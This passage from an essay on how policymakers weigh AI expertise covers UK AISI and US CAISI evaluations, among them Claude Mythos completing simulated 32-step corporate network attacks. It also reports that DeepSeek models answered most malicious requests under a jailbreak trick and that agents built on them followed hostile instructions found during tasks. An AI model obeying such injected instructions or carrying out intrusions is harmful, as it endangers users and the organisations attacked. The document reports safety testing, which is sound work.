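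A witness's **interests** are easier for an outsider to see. Hammond points out that Nvidia employs many experts on chips but also profits from the rules on selling them. A member could reasonably prefer a witness with nothing to gain, but with AI nearly everyone stands to gain something. CRS was asking for $1.6 million a year to hire five data scientists and AI developers and use better models, so it had a reason to say that free tools were inadequate. It also had a reason to show that AI can't replace its analysts. Anthropic could benefit from a reputation for having the most powerful model, although it was also turning customers away. Such interests are a reason to check these claims, but they don't make the claims false.

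Goldman puts more hope in track records. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, she has good evidence that the astronomer is an expert, even if she still doesn't understand astronomy. The method fails for claims about human extinction by 2100, because nobody can have a track record on those. It could work for short-range claims about AI if witnesses made predictions precise enough to check, but hearings seldom require that, and Congress does not routinely score its witnesses' accuracy.

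A committee could start with the test that the Congressional Research Service has planned for fiscal 2027. Before the results come in, the committee could ask each witness to predict what share of each of the five products' summaries will meet the service's standards. One test would show little about any witness, since all five products could improve for the same reason. But if the committee did this several times a year, it would gradually learn which witnesses understand what AI can do.

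### Whether technical training helps

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the member best placed to judge AI without relying on briefings and personal use. He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science, led a House task force on AI that produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024.

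His training should help him ask which model someone tested and notice when a claim goes beyond the results. Some of his proposals would give Congress better evidence. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would give the federal AI testing centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A related bill would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and accept outside review. But a member doesn't need a degree in AI to see the value of outside review. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat and former mayor, says both large developers and safety advocates already support outside audits.

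Obernolte's degree dates from the 1990s, and in Ballantyne's terms expertise can go out of date. The degree also does not settle the most disputed part of his draft, a ban on states regulating how companies build AI models, which would last three years unless Congress renews it. Kratsios argues that a patchwork of state laws favours the biggest companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. Opponents do not want to lose state safeguards, including two California laws on disclosing training data and labelling AI-made content. Studying AI gives a member little help in choosing between these positions, because the choice depends on how far to trust Congress to act, what compliance costs a small firm and how states would use their powers.

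Nobody seems to have tested whether members with technical training make better predictions about AI than their colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of local officials across the United States, which Sophia Hatz and colleagues conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans supported it too. The surveys recorded what officials believed and wanted, so they can't show whose beliefs were accurate. The findings also may not apply to members of Congress, who have more staff and deal with far more lobbyists than a county commissioner does.

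Even if Obernolte judges AI well, he needs a majority of the House to agree with him. Eleven of the bills he made from the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. Most of the colleagues who will vote on them can't check his technical claims, so to them he is another expert with good credentials and an obvious interest in passing his own bills.

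## Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Since 2023 the British and American governments have employed specialists to test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The testers give models tasks and count how many the models complete, whereas Lighthill's official assessment of 1973 relied on reading and on what researchers told him. Officials who read the test results need to know what the tasks were and what the testers left out, but they don't need to understand how a model works.

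### The two bodies

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* gives its budget as about £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

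The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities. It remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

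CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, AISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI employs some well-known specialists, though the private sector pays such people far more than a government can. One of them is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as people intend.

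Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, such as those CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had worried members of Congress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level versions. Mythos completed them 73% of the time.

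Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack on a company requires many steps in the right order. For the second kind of test, AISI built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

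The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, it had no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. On the other hand, AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the results were still improving at that limit. The test may therefore have understated what the model could do with more computing power and overstated how well it would do against a typical company.

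AISI concluded that Mythos was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access. It was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, on the ordinary computers.

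In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show on their own that the model had improved. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their combined nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed the second simulation, in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement much more likely.

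### What ministers did with the result

Journalists interpreted the April test differently, each emphasising one half of AISI's conclusion. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, presented it as a warning, whereas Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question was still unsettled.

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, they quoted AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed".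 They asked company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions.

A week later the government invited companies to sign a pledge to improve their security and announced £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow* reports that only 1% of British businesses held the certificate.

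Ministers' advice that companies strengthen their defences fitted the evidence well, because AISI had found a danger to weakly defended systems. The advice did not depend on whether Mythos could defeat good defences, which AISI had left open. It would also have been sensible if the model had turned out less dangerous than it looked, since criminals were attacking British companies long before Mythos.

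### Measuring is not forecasting

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that "the trajectory is clear" and that businesses should plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. Computer Weekly adds that, according to AISI, the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, having previously doubled every eight.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains where such figures come from. Its testers work out how long each task in a set of cyber exercises would take a human expert. They then estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, they fit a curve to the best models over time:

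*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Here *H*₀ is the length of task at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The table shows what different doubling times would imply for a model that starts at 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
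|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 4 months | 2.1 hours | 17 hours |

A government that made a two-year plan in November would have found in February that the same method gave a figure more than four times as high. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", in comments reposted on longform.social.

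AISI had written that the curve was "not a future prediction", and it had checked how far the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated that METR's separate measurements of software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. These are good reasons to trust the estimate as a description of the past. However, the next two models did not follow the curve, and a check that used only models already tested could not have shown whether they would.

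The test was also becoming too easy. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos solved all six every time, so AISI could tell that the model's limit was higher, but not how much higher. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, AISI had not timed anyone and relied on experts' estimates of how long people would take.

The ministers' figure of four months is slightly shorter than AISI's February estimate, perhaps because they had seen a more recent one. More seriously, the figure seems to describe AI capabilities in general, when AISI had measured one set of cyber tasks. Preparing for rapid progress was still reasonable, because businesses lose little by improving their security too early. But AISI could not tell from measuring current models how good the next ones would be. The AI specialists in the forecasting tournament had the same difficulty, and also expected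 too little progress.

### Open-weight models

In July 2026 AISI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it later. The lag between the two kinds is a rough estimate of how long companies have to prepare before criminals can use today's best hacking abilities without restrictions.

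AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short exercises, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than exercises. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the 4-month figure.

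AISI thought its method probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible results from them. It said the result did not predict whether future open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. It also wrote that readers could draw no inferences about other capabilities, so measuring how far open-weight models lagged in biology, for example, would require another test.

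UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But it was far less reliable than Mythos and averaged only 17 steps. Opus 4.6, which was five months older than Kimi K3, had averaged 16, so the result fits AISI's estimate of the lag. Like AISI in April, the testers warned that the simulated network had no defenders.

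### The American evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek show more clearly how politics can affect the way officials present a measurement. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions they came across while working for a user.

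Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the testers examined three models from one Chinese company, so they had no results for French or Canadian AI, or for other Chinese developers. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden access or stolen data. That is a fair reply to anyone who took the report as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't answer the main findings, because a company can suffer if outsiders can easily hijack the AI it uses, even if the developer meant no harm.

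In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI based its estimate on the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Like Dreyfuss and Raux, it assumed that success depends on ability and difficulty, so that the probability that AI system *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

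Here *θᵢ* is the system's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus should have about a 75% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

This method gives each system a single ability, much as the trivia players in an earlier experiment expected an AI's scores in different subjects to rise and fall together. The results for separate benchmarks are more varied:

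| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% |
| Expert-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The model scored higher than Opus on four, all in mathematics or science, and much lower on several others. The figure of eight months is an average that gives equal weight to five fields, so it may not describe the work a particular user wants done. Someone who needs help only with mathematics could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was not behind Opus, while a software company would see a large gap.

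The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, but an independent index shows it staying roughly constant. In CAISI's favour, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, though this does not show that the selection was fair. Some of the benchmarks were also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which we would not expect from simple propaganda.

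AISI has less reason than CAISI to want an American lead, and its results for the same DeepSeek model were fairly similar. It put the model five months behind on short cyber exercises and at least seven months behind on the 32-step attack. Those figures cover only computer security, so they can't confirm CAISI's overall estimate, but they make it harder to dismiss CAISI's work as politically motivated.

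### Dependence on developers

Both bodies can test unreleased models only if developers let them. Critics can reasonably worry that a company will stop cooperating when it has most to hide, or that testers will soften their reports to keep their access. So far, developers have mostly cooperated. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. These documents list none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that nobody published.

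The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official explaining that "they're American companies". AISI had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

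In October the White House reversed its decision after lobbying from Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. AISI's larger budget and staff had not helped it get Mythos 5.1. A law could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models first, but it would not help with models that companies release only in America. Testers do not face this obstacle with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

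### Political pressure

CAISI has had more trouble with its own government. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason.

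In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order gave the job of developing classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

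A detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Hartford and The Decoder could criticise the DeepSeek reports only because CAISI had published them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the administration's security aims but asked it to allow as much publication as possible.

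The ban was not complete, since CAISI published the Kimi K3 results with AISI in July. But Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. If officials can choose which results to release, they can give a misleading picture even when every published number is correct. The old Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress, so it could refuse the Pentagon's request to withdraw a paper. CAISI works for the Commerce Secretary, and its results may reflect badly on the administration's policies.

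Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law now provides $20 million a year, down from $100 million in his draft. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and help it recruit, but would not necessarily stop officials from replacing its director or delaying a report.

### What the testers do not know

The testers' competence is narrow too. Someone who can build a 32-step attack knows what a skilled intruder has to do. She would also need to know how criminals choose targets, how quickly companies repair weaknesses and what insurers will pay for to predict how much British companies will lose to AI-assisted crime. AISI partly makes up for this by working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on real attacks. AISI also plans simulations with active defenders, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the Mythos test. Even these simulations would not show how often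 criminals will attack or which companies will be unprepared.

Some decisions would be hard even with perfect tests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

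Transformer sees this as evidence that the administration had sidelined its own experts, which it probably had. But CAISI could not have settled the matter by measuring the model more carefully, because officials had to decide how much risk to accept, what they owed to allies who wanted to use the model, and how much to harm an American company. Good measurements would have helped them judge how large one of those risks was. Without those measurements, they were more likely to follow whichever adviser or company had spoken to them last.

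British ministers have used their testers' results more, but they have also made claims that go beyond those results. In October, Narayan said an AI breach of the country's cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He pointed to an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website. That incident is relevant evidence, but he gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

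He also said companies should not release systems whose risks they can't adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Whether developers should face such an obligation depends partly on how dangerous their models are, which AISI can help measure. It also depends on how much delay and lost investment the public will accept for greater safety, and AISI's staff have no more authority on that question than other voters.
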